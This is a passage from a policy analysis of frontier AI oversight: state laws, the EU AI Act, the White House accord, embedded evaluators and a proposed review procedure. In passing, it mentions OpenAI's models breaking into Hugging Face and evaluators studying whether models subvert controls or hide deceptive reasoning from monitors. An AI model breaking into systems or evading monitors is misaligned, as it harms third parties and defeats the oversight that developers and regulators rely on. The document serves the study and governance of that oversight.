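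New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same pattern. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. The ban would have been hard to apply, because "unreasonable" is no clearer than "material", but a court could at least have ruled that a company had misjudged the risk.

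Illinois's SB 315 instead requires developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Because the audits are annual, a developer can't avoid review by calling a change minor. But a developer may release several models between audits, so the auditor will often be examining decisions about models that people have been using for months.

### What happened to California's multi-stakeholder regulators

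California came closest to putting the word "multistakeholder" into AI law, with a bill that CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks through its versions. In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. These organizations could have certified an AI model as safe and withdrawn the certificate if the model stopped meeting their requirements. Certification would have given the developer a defence in later lawsuits over injury or property damage.

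Even these organisations might not have been multi-stakeholder bodies in the ICANN sense. The legislature's summaries describe a private entity with an acceptable plan for reducing risk, and list no groups that had to be represented in it. The attorney general would have made the rules for such plans, with stakeholders only giving input.

Legislators then weakened the legal defence to a presumption, which a plaintiff could rebut, that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Next they replaced the organisations with a state commission and "independent verification organizations", then dropped the commission. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency, which must publish criteria for designating auditors as verification organisations by January 2028.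 Developers may pay these auditors at market rates, but the payment terms may not depend on what the auditors find.

The law explicitly makes hiring an auditor optional for developers, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework "voluntary". Developers still have some reason to hire one, because in a lawsuit over harm a court can treat an audit to the law's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

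The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards and write the criteria. These groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but no other members are required. The agency consults consumer, labour and civil society organisations, among others, "as appropriate". The working groups' findings go to the legislature in a report, so the groups have some influence over the rules but no vote on them, and no role in decisions about particular releases.

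An earlier draft of the law defined an audit as an assessment of whether a model met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final version, the auditor assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Controls are easier to check, and auditors have long experience with them in finance. But a company can have excellent controls for following a framework that accepts too much risk.

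Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, at the same time. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. They must avoid financial and business ties that could impair their judgement. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the registry.

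Here, too, legislators softened the draft. It would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company later therefore has a reason to be lenient. The broader rule against conflicts of interest may cover some of these cases, but it would be harder to enforce than a fixed period.

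### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the division between essential and non-essential elements that its courts apply to delegated powers. It adds a further layer below, a code of practice that companies can choose to sign. For the most capable general-purpose models, the layers divide up like this:

| Layer | What it settles | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The Act | Companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models | Parliament and the Council |
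| Delegated acts | Changes to the computing threshold, now 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Implementing acts | Whether to give the Code general validity across the EU; procedures for the Commission's own evaluations | The Commission, supervised by a committee of member states |
| Code of Practice | How a company can show that it meets its duties | Independent experts draft; each company decides whether to sign |

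The threshold in the second row is tied to computing power and goes out of date quickly, which is a reason to delegate it. One could argue that the legislature should have kept the power to set it, since it determines which companies have these duties at all, but the two legislative bodies did keep a veto over any change. ICANN's members had no comparable power when staff altered the exact-match rule.

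Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025 as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders, commented on three drafts. The companies that build the models also had separate workshops with the drafters. The Commission and a board of member state representatives then assessed the finished text as adequate.

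Of the instruments here, this is the closest to how ICANN makes policy. A broad consultation was followed by expert drafting and government acceptance, but the participants had no vote and the experts didn't need their consensus. Companies can also decline to sign, an option that a registry bound by ICANN's consensus policies doesn't have. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties, but has to show another way of doing so.

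A company that signs the safety chapter sends the Commission's AI Office its safety framework, any later updates, and a report on each covered model around the time of release. It also agrees to have qualified outside evaluators test each model, with some exceptions, mainly for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model and now wants to sell a smaller, cheaper version. It can skip the outside evaluators and write a less detailed report if it compares the two and finds that the new model meets three conditions. The new model must not create any materially different route to a catastrophe. It must not score as more dangerous on quick tests of the relevant abilities. It must also have no known difference, such as in its tools or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk.

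This is a sensible way to keep reviewers for the cases that need them, and it resembles the nuclear screening rule. One advantage over that rule is that the earlier model must generally have been through the full risk assessment itself, so a company can't easily build a chain of models that are each only slightly riskier than the last. But the company makes the comparison first, and a quick test may miss the kind of new ability that outside evaluators would look for.

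Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these companies. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to a model that seems dangerous. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

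These powers are much stronger than anything in the American state laws, but they don't include approval before release. A company reports to the AI Office and may then put the model on the market without waiting for an answer. The Commission can act only after release, and a recall does little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

### Federal access and the White House accord

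The US federal government sees some AI models before release. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A bank or power company with early access could use the time to fix flaws that the model finds in its systems. Developers that take part are not asking these recipients for permission to release the model.

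Chris Lehane of OpenAI welcomed the order and called for safety frameworks informed by "broad stakeholder input" (Fortune, 2026). The government then kept the review framework private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting about frontier regulation that August, attended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and reports that smaller developers were unhappy. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). Some secrecy about test questions is reasonable, because a developer could train its model to pass them. There seems to be less reason to keep the conditions for a review secret, and outsiders who don't know them can't tell whether a company has avoided one.

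The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported. Each signatory agreed to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
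2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Under the White House AI accord, an outside reviewer assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so if it had chosen to monitor only its riskiest training runs, as OpenAI had before the break-in at Hugging Face, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring worked as planned. A good auditor would probably also mention the unmonitored runs, but the accord doesn't require it.

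Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, and leaves the companies to meet regularly and develop standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message as "police yourselves". That is a little harsh, since the third layer brings in an outsider, though the company chooses who it is. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but didn't name any members or explain what it would do.

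### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside an AI developer for weeks or months, with access to some of its internal systems. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. These were large promises, because outside testers usually receive a finished model and a short deadline.

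Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may object publicly to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

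METR is the only evaluator known to have this much access at Anthropic. The company is developing three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, has published a pilot review of one Risk Report and is now working on the chemical and biological chapter of the next. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is also at an early stage.

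OpenAI followed on 16 November with four pilot projects, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
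- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward. A second project, on monitoring, still needs an agreed scope.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception and manipulation among the behaviours that those tests should capture.
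- **Goodfire**, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors have less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

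Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Under the publication rules, Apollo can't publish anything based on the conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from a report, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours and let Apollo warn readers when something is missing. They would also make many employees think carefully before saying anything, particularly after OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. All three later criticised the new terms.

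The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He is right that nobody is assigned to check, for instance, whether staff pause a suspicious run within 30 minutes. Some of the work comes fairly close, because Apollo will examine whether dangerous reasoning would be detectable, and METR's second project would test the monitors. Transluce also hopes to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks to learn how test results inform release decisions, which would be the closest any of the four projects comes to reviewing one.

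Both companies choose their evaluators, which also raises concerns about independence. For example, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the idea down.

By early December 2026, the evaluators had completed more work at Anthropic, where METR had reviewed several Risk Reports over the previous year, than under OpenAI's new programme, whose longest pilot should run until about March. METR had also investigated the Hugging Face incident and stress-tested OpenAI's monitors before the programme began. The programme's announced terms cover access and publication, but none lets an evaluator delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in developers' decisions.

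The table compares the arrangements that have started or will start by January 2027, which leaves out the Illinois audits.

| Instrument | Review trigger | Who reviews | What they review | Can they stop a release? | Who has a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | None; framework changes and new models trigger publication | No advance reviewer; state offices receive reports | Incidents and compliance, afterwards | No, but the state can seek penalties | State officials |
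| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer volunteers | Auditors that meet state criteria, once these exist | Internal controls | No | Auditors; company engineers and safety experts advise on criteria |
| EU AI Act | Information gaps, suspected systemic risk or an expert panel's alert | The Commission, with experts it appoints | Compliance and the risks of a model | Yes, usually after it has begun | Officials and experts |
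| EU Code of Practice | A new model, unless it is similarly safe | Outside evaluators; the AI Office receives reports | One model and its safeguards | Evaluators no; the Commission can use its powers under the Act | Experts; a wider group commented on the Code |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The developer agrees to give early access | Federal agencies and some infrastructure operators | One model before release | No power to refuse under the voluntary scheme | Officials and selected companies |
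| White House accord | A general promise, with no stated event | An auditor or evaluator that the company chooses | Whether controls work as the company intended | No | The auditor; a board committee gets the report |
| METR at Anthropic | Continuing access by agreement | Six METR employees | Risks, incidents and company practices | No | Experts |
| OpenAI's four pilots | An agreed project | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Selected training runs, tests and monitoring | No | Experts |

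## Which frontier AI decisions need multi-stakeholder review

Several proposals would bring outsiders further into frontier AI decisions than current laws and agreements do. The proposals differ on who should decide, and they cover very different decisions, from one researcher's request for access to the level of risk a whole country should accept.

### The main proposals

In 2022 developers had little in common in how they released models. Meta published widely, OpenAI gave the public access only through an online interface, and Google released only papers about its largest models. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, objected to each company choosing alone. They proposed a review board, with members from universities, industry and civil society, to handle requests from outside researchers:

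1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it most wants.
2. A researcher sends a proposal of two or three pages, stating the access needed and how to manage the risks.
3. At least three board members, including the developer, review it. The chairs recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it.
4. The developer makes the final decision. If it goes against the recommendation, the wider community can see that it did.

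Liang and colleagues expected shared norms to develop from many such cases. The board seems well suited to its purpose, but they deliberately excluded product launches from its scope. Extending it to launches would be hard because reviewers can judge one researcher's aims and precautions, but not those of millions of customers.

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, divide the work differently. A government would set the results it wants, license private companies to regulate AI developers, and require every developer to hire one. The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and could lose their licences if they missed the government's goals. Hadfield and Clark propose this because legislatures can't write technical rules fast enough, and the industry bodies that can write them end up making value choices that should belong to people who answer to voters. They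 first circulated the idea in 2019 and published a journal version in 2026. Clark works at Anthropic.

One proposal gives the example of the risk that somebody uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. A developer would have to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find out whether its safeguards fail. An expert group would license these companies based on a principle such as whether their work justifies "high confidence" that a model can withstand state-of-the-art attacks.

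This division between public ends and private means is less clean than it looks, because the same experts would also decide what "high confidence" means, which largely determines how much risk of a biological attack everyone else has to live with. One expert might accept a 1% chance that the safeguards fail while another might find it appalling, and no test result could show which of them was right. The division works only if someone with a claim to speak for the public defines the phrase first.

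By 2026 the heads of the largest developers were asking for outside review. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would fund the body and at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board's seats, and industry, government and open-source developers would have some of the rest. In September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the three companies were planning such a body.

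SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Both plans would rely heavily on experts or officials. Altman's "others" could allow wider membership, but he seems mainly to have wanted a body that sets standards and analyses risks.

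The blueprint from the advocacy group ARI (2026) separates two jobs that these plans tend to combine. The federal government would set minimum standards that define an adequate safety framework, and independent reviewers would verify that developers meet them. People who disagree about who should set the standards could then still agree that experts should check compliance.

### Leaving decisions to developers or governments

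Developers know their own models best and can act within hours, which matters when a model is attacking somebody's computers. But their private judgements affect everyone else, and competition distorts those judgements. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that each company can slow only its own work, so all of them may move faster than any of them thinks wise.

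A capable regulator with a clear mandate has a better democratic claim to review frontier AI decisions than any committee of interested groups, because voters can remove the government behind it. Governments also have the power to block these decisions. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would create a frontier AI regulator with power to seek significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

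But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about cyberattacks pushed American officials to improvise regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A national regulator also answers only to its own citizens. A hospital in Kenya may run software that an American model can break into, but neither the hospital nor its patients have a say in how the United States regulates that model. This is probably the best argument for a wider body, and it applies mainly to dangers that cross borders.

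ICT4Peace (2026) would therefore limit binding international rules to extreme risks of that kind, such as loss of control over a frontier system or its use in biological or cyber attacks. Its precedent is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when countries agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system and left other banks to national regulators. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would give a similarly narrow mission to a new organisation led by the European Union.

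### Whether ICANN is a good model

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) presents ICANN as a success that AI governance could learn from. ICANN's structure includes formal groups with defined roles, lets affected parties help write the rules, and ultimately allows directors to be removed. In practice, though, registries and registrars attend its implementation meetings much more regularly than other groups do.

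Mark Datysgeld raised a more basic objection in the comments under CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. He pointed out that almost everyone on the internet needs the same central list of domain endings, so whoever manages the list has power over registries and registrars. AI has no such list, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights can retrain and run it without permission. Governments can control other things, including the supply of computing power and the main distribution platforms, but an AI body would need a law or contracts to get the kind of power that ICANN gets from managing the list.

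Charles Mok, a long-time ICANN participant, rejects the organization as a model for AI in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*. He thinks the early internet needed one shared system, whereas most countries want a choice of AI systems and some control over their own. He still wants AI governance to borrow ICANN's bottom-up decisions and its sharing of power, which he finds missing everywhere. CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, a reply to Mok, calls for a mandate that covers conduct as well as a board's decisions. The warning is fair for AI too, because a body that reviewed only written policies could not have reviewed OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face.

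Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, wants to copy the internet's wider arrangement, in which several organisations each do a limited job. After a computer worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, specialists set up response teams in many countries and sectors, and in 1990 they created a forum for the teams to share what they knew. Komaitis proposes a similar network of AI testing institutes. His aim is to prevent any single actor from controlling the knowledge that governing AI requires, rather than to give every group an equal seat.

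That would improve the checking considerably, but it would not settle whose risk tolerance should prevail, because two institutes can agree fully on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it should be released.

### Secrecy, competence and capture

Reviewers need details that would help an attacker, such as which tests a safeguard failed, so anyone who proposes involving twenty organisations has to explain how to prevent leaks. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an outside supervisor read the full record of a decision while the public gets a summary, including who made the decision and whether anyone challenged it. Officials could classify the record's contents but not its existence. A multi-stakeholder body could work the same way, with a few experts with security clearance reporting the facts to members, who vote on what to accept.

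Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that keeping the White House's review rules private helped the large companies that had previewed them, since open-source developers were largely left out.

The competence objection, that most members of a broad body could not tell a good evaluation from a bad one, also applies to experts. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that no institution has done frontier evaluation at scale. Komaitis adds that governments risk depending on the companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies.

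Asking each group only what it can answer would be quicker than the usual proposal of training more evaluators, which would take years. A patients' organisation can say whether a faster drug search is worth some added risk of an engineered virus, even though it can't judge whether a model is able to design one. Engineers can also lack the expertise to answer some questions. Hadfield and Clark give the example of an international technical standard on bias in AI that measures discrimination with statistics, although courts and regulators elsewhere use a much richer legal concept of discrimination to decide such cases.

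Capture is harder to answer. A private regulator wants to please the developers who pay it, and Hadfield and Clark admit that competition may not help if only two or three companies build a given kind of AI. They cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the FAA's oversight of the 737 MAX as warnings about relying on intermediaries that the government supervises poorly. CFR proposes keeping industry money out of the process that defines "safe" and "tested", and using it for shared testing equipment instead. That is stricter than Hassabis's plan, in which developers would fund the body.

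ICANN's attendance records show that money is only one form of influence. Paying civil society members for their time would help, and so would barring any single group from blocking a decision. Developers also need seats. Liang and colleagues thought that a board without developers might lose touch with reality, but that the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers.

### The timing problem

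Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a capabilities index. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead on that index changed about every seven weeks. ICANN's first Guidance Process took 483 days to reach a Council decision. At that rate, the lead would have changed about ten times during a process of that length.

| Length of review | Changes of lead in that time |
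|---|---|
| 30 days, the most that Hassabis proposed | 0.6 |
| 90 days, an invented target for a standing body | 1.8 |
| 245 days, ICANN's own estimate for a Guidance Process | 5.0 |
| 483 days, ICANN's first Guidance Process | 9.9 |

By the same figure, if every new leading model needed a 483-day review, about ten reviews would be open at any time, and members would be studying models that developers had mostly replaced. The true number would be higher, because developers also release many models that never take the lead.

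A change of lead is a rough measure and a poor guide to how dangerous the new model is. Part of ICANN's delay came from bad scheduling rather than consultation, and a standing body with paid staff could surely work faster. But even if each review took only 90 days, the lead would change nearly twice while a model was held back, and developers would fight hard to avoid the review.

Rules last longer than models, so a slow body is better suited to reviewing rules than releases. But ICANN's pace is too slow even for rules. A 483-day review of Anthropic's February 2026 policy would have ended in June 2027, at least four versions too late. A multi-stakeholder body for frontier AI therefore has to work several times faster than ICANN and leave most amendments unreviewed.

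### A procedure for sorting decisions

The procedure below is this reference's own synthesis. It draws on ICANN's record, the nuclear and medical rules and the proposals above, but nobody has adopted or tested it, and its deadlines are only illustrative. For any decision about a frontier model or its safeguards, the classifier asks three questions:

1. Does the decision change how much catastrophic risk the developer accepts, or who bears that risk, by more than a minimal amount?
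2. Does it depart from a rule that the developer or the review body has adopted?
3. If it proves to be a mistake, will the developer be unable to reverse it?

A decision goes to multi-stakeholder review if the answer to any of the three questions is yes. If all three answers are no, independent experts verify the evidence and check that the decision follows the existing rule. The comparison is always with the most specific rule in force. The third question is about the decision itself rather than its effects, since a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers even though it can't undo harm the model has already done.

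Emergency restrictions can take effect first and be reviewed later. For example, a developer that finds its model breaking into other companies' systems should shut the model off at once. This exception covers only measures that reduce access or capability. Lifting a restriction counts as a new decision, but if the developer stated the conditions for lifting it when imposing it, experts need only verify that the developer has met them.

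| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The developer | Files a notice that names the person responsible, answers the three questions and includes any evidence against its answers |
| By day 5 | Three classifiers, chosen by lot from a list that the review body approves | Decide the route |
| By day 12 | Any member group, outside evaluator, government safety institute or employee | May challenge the route |
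| By day 19 | Three different classifiers | Settle any challenge |
| By day 30 | Independent experts | Finish verification, if that is the route |
| By day 90 | The multi-stakeholder body | Votes, if that is the route; without a majority, the existing rule stays |
| Emergencies | The developer, then the body | The restriction applies at once; the developer files a notice within 3 days, and the body reviews it within 30 |

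The developer proposes a route but doesn't choose it. No classifier may take money from an AI developer. If the classifiers miss their deadline, the decision goes to the fuller review, so a developer gains nothing by overloading them with documents. A single challenge is enough to get a second opinion, whereas at ICANN a review team normally has to agree first. Employees could submit challenges confidentially.

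The body would decide by majority, since Hadfield and Clark are right that people can't be expected to reach consensus on questions of value. Its members would include developers, organisations that depend on the models, civil society groups and governments, and no group would be large enough to win or block a vote alone.

Nobody can currently impose all this. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest starting with publication, which one company can do alone, then moving to contracts and finally to law. A developer could begin by publishing its notices and answers to the three questions. If a large developer covered by California's SB 53 wrote the procedure into its safety framework, the state's attorney general could enforce it, at least until the company amended the framework.

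### Six decisions sorted

| Decision | Changes the accepted risk, or who bears it? | Departs from an adopted rule? | Irreversible? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Yes | Yes | No | Multi-stakeholder review |
| OpenAI finds that GPT-6 Astra has reached its Critical cyber level | No | No | No | Expert verification |
| OpenAI limits Astra's cyber features | Yes | No | No | Immediate effect, then multi-stakeholder review |
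| OpenAI restarts its paused training run | Unclear | No | No | Expert verification if the conditions for restarting already existed; otherwise multi-stakeholder review |
| A developer releases the weights of a frontier model | Yes | Depends on its framework | Yes | Multi-stakeholder review, preferably of a standing rule |
| A developer loosens a misuse filter within an agreed limit | No | No | No | Expert verification |

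The pause pledge is the clearest case for review, because Anthropic replaced a promise about its own risk with promises that depend partly on its competitors. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone might well have persuaded the reviewers to accept the new rule, perhaps with a stronger promise about what to do when several companies are level.

Some people would object to reviewing the change at all, because Anthropic made the pledge voluntarily. If dropping a pledge triggers a 90-day review but never making one triggers no review, companies will pledge less. To prevent this, the procedure also needs a minimum standard for every developer, as in ARI's blueprint, so that companies that never made a pledge can be reviewed when they depart from the standard.

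OpenAI had already defined the Critical level, so deciding whether Astra had reached it depended mainly on evidence. Experts could repeat some of the attacks and check whether the model worked without step-by-step guidance. They should examine a finding that a model has *not* crossed a threshold even more closely, because that finding saves the developer money.

The difficult part is deciding how sure a company has to be before it tightens its controls. OpenAI tightened its controls before it was sure about Astra. Under the procedure, that was an emergency restriction and needed no permission. But the multi-stakeholder body should decide, once for all models, whether "cannot rule out" should always be enough, because that is a question about acceptable risk.

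OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities. This protects people from attackers, but it also determines which defenders can use the model to find flaws in their own systems. If a large bank gets access and a small hospital does not, the hospital bears more of the risk. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether this is a redistribution of risk or an ordinary safeguard that any Critical model needs.

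Under the procedure, the limits apply immediately and the wider body reviews the criteria for access afterwards. Experts could then admit individual applicants under those criteria. OpenAI would need a new classification to open the features to many more customers later.

OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August 2026, ten days after saying the run was on hold. If it had set the conditions for restarting in advance, such as working isolation and monitors on every run, experts could have verified that they were met within those ten days or soon after. But if it decided how much protection was enough as it went, it was also deciding how much risk to accept.

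The break-in at Hugging Face makes it hard to argue that training is private research that needs no outside review. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, so a record that begins with the release misses the earlier decisions that made it inevitable.

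Still, a 90-day review of every restart would give companies a strong reason never to pause. It would be better for developers to publish the conditions for restarting when they announce a pause. They would then wait at most 30 days to restart, and the 90-day review would apply only to developers that chose not to publish conditions.

**Open weights.** A developer can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Supporters of open release expect faster innovation, more transparency and less concentration of power, while critics fear that it will help malicious users and make misuse harder to detect or stop (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). More testing can narrow the disagreement about misuse, but it can't settle how much misuse to accept in return for breaking up a concentrated market. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly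 treats open models at the frontier as both a technical and a political question.

Reviewing each open release separately would bring back the timing problem. The body could instead adopt a standing rule, much as the FDA authorises a plan for future software changes. Experts would then check each release against the rule. For example, the rule might allow a developer to release weights if the model, even after hostile retraining, gives no more help with a list of dangerous tasks than a named public model. The named model would have to stay the same until the body chose another, because if every release became the new baseline, small increases in dangerous capability could add up to a large one.

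Suppose a misuse filter lets through 4 of every 1,000 dangerous biology requests in testing and wrongly refuses 50,000 of every million harmless ones (these numbers are invented). Students complain, so the developer proposes a looser version that lets through 8 of every 1,000 dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 10,000 of every million harmless ones.

If the review body has already agreed that a filter must stop at least 99% of dangerous requests, experts only need to verify that a looser setting meets that limit. If there is no agreed limit, someone has to decide whether sparing 40,000 people a mistaken refusal is worth letting through twice as many dangerous requests. An engineer can measure both numbers but has no special authority to decide how to weigh them. The same adjustment can therefore need review by the whole body at one company but not at another, depending on what each has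 agreed beforehand.

### How a developer could game the procedure

The easiest way to avoid review is to split a change into pieces. If four successive changes to a filter each let through 25% more dangerous requests, the filter ends up letting through about 2.4 times as many (1.25^4 ≈ 2.44), although each change might pass as minimal. The people who classify changes should therefore compare each one with the last version that somebody outside the company reviewed. This means keeping track of old versions, which is more work, but otherwise the word "minimal" gives little protection.

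A developer could also write its rules so vaguely that no decision would depart from them. The first question would still catch a large change in risk, but only if the classifiers could tell what risk the company had accepted before. They could treat a missing limit as a reason for fuller review, which would give companies a reason to write precise rules. Companies might then write precise but very permissive rules, which the minimum standard would have to address.

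Test results are easier to manipulate than labels. A team that wants a low capability score can skip the techniques that get the best performance from a model, or leave out the tools an attacker would use. Experts who see only the final report will probably miss this, so they need enough access to rerun some tests themselves. They also need to choose which tests, because a company that knows the selection in advance can prepare for it.

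A company might also weaken the review by filing the notice only after it has signed large contracts, announced a launch date and connected the model to its customers' systems. The release would still be reversible in principle, but the reviewers would be under great pressure to approve it. The company should file the notice before making any commitment that would make a refusal very expensive, though people will disagree about when that is. Calling a project "research" or "internal" should make no difference, because the three questions apply whether or not the company plans a release.

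A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny could abuse even the emergency exception. It could cut off an outside researcher who had found something embarrassing and call it a security measure. The restriction would last until the review, up to 30 days later, which could be long enough to complete a launch. One remedy is to let existing evaluators keep their access during an emergency unless they caused it.

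Other members can exploit the classification process too. A rival developer might challenge every notice to slow a competitor down, and a group that opposes a model could claim that any change at all alters who bears the risk. That claim would usually be true in a narrow sense, since nearly every decision about a widely used product shifts some risk from one person to another. The classifiers would have to insist on an estimate of how much risk shifts, and publish their reasons so that later panels could treat similar cases alike. They would sometimes be wrong. Wrongly choosing the slower route would delay a developer by about two months, while wrongly choosing the faster one could put a model's weights on thousands of computers with no way to get them back, so it makes sense to choose the slower route in close cases.
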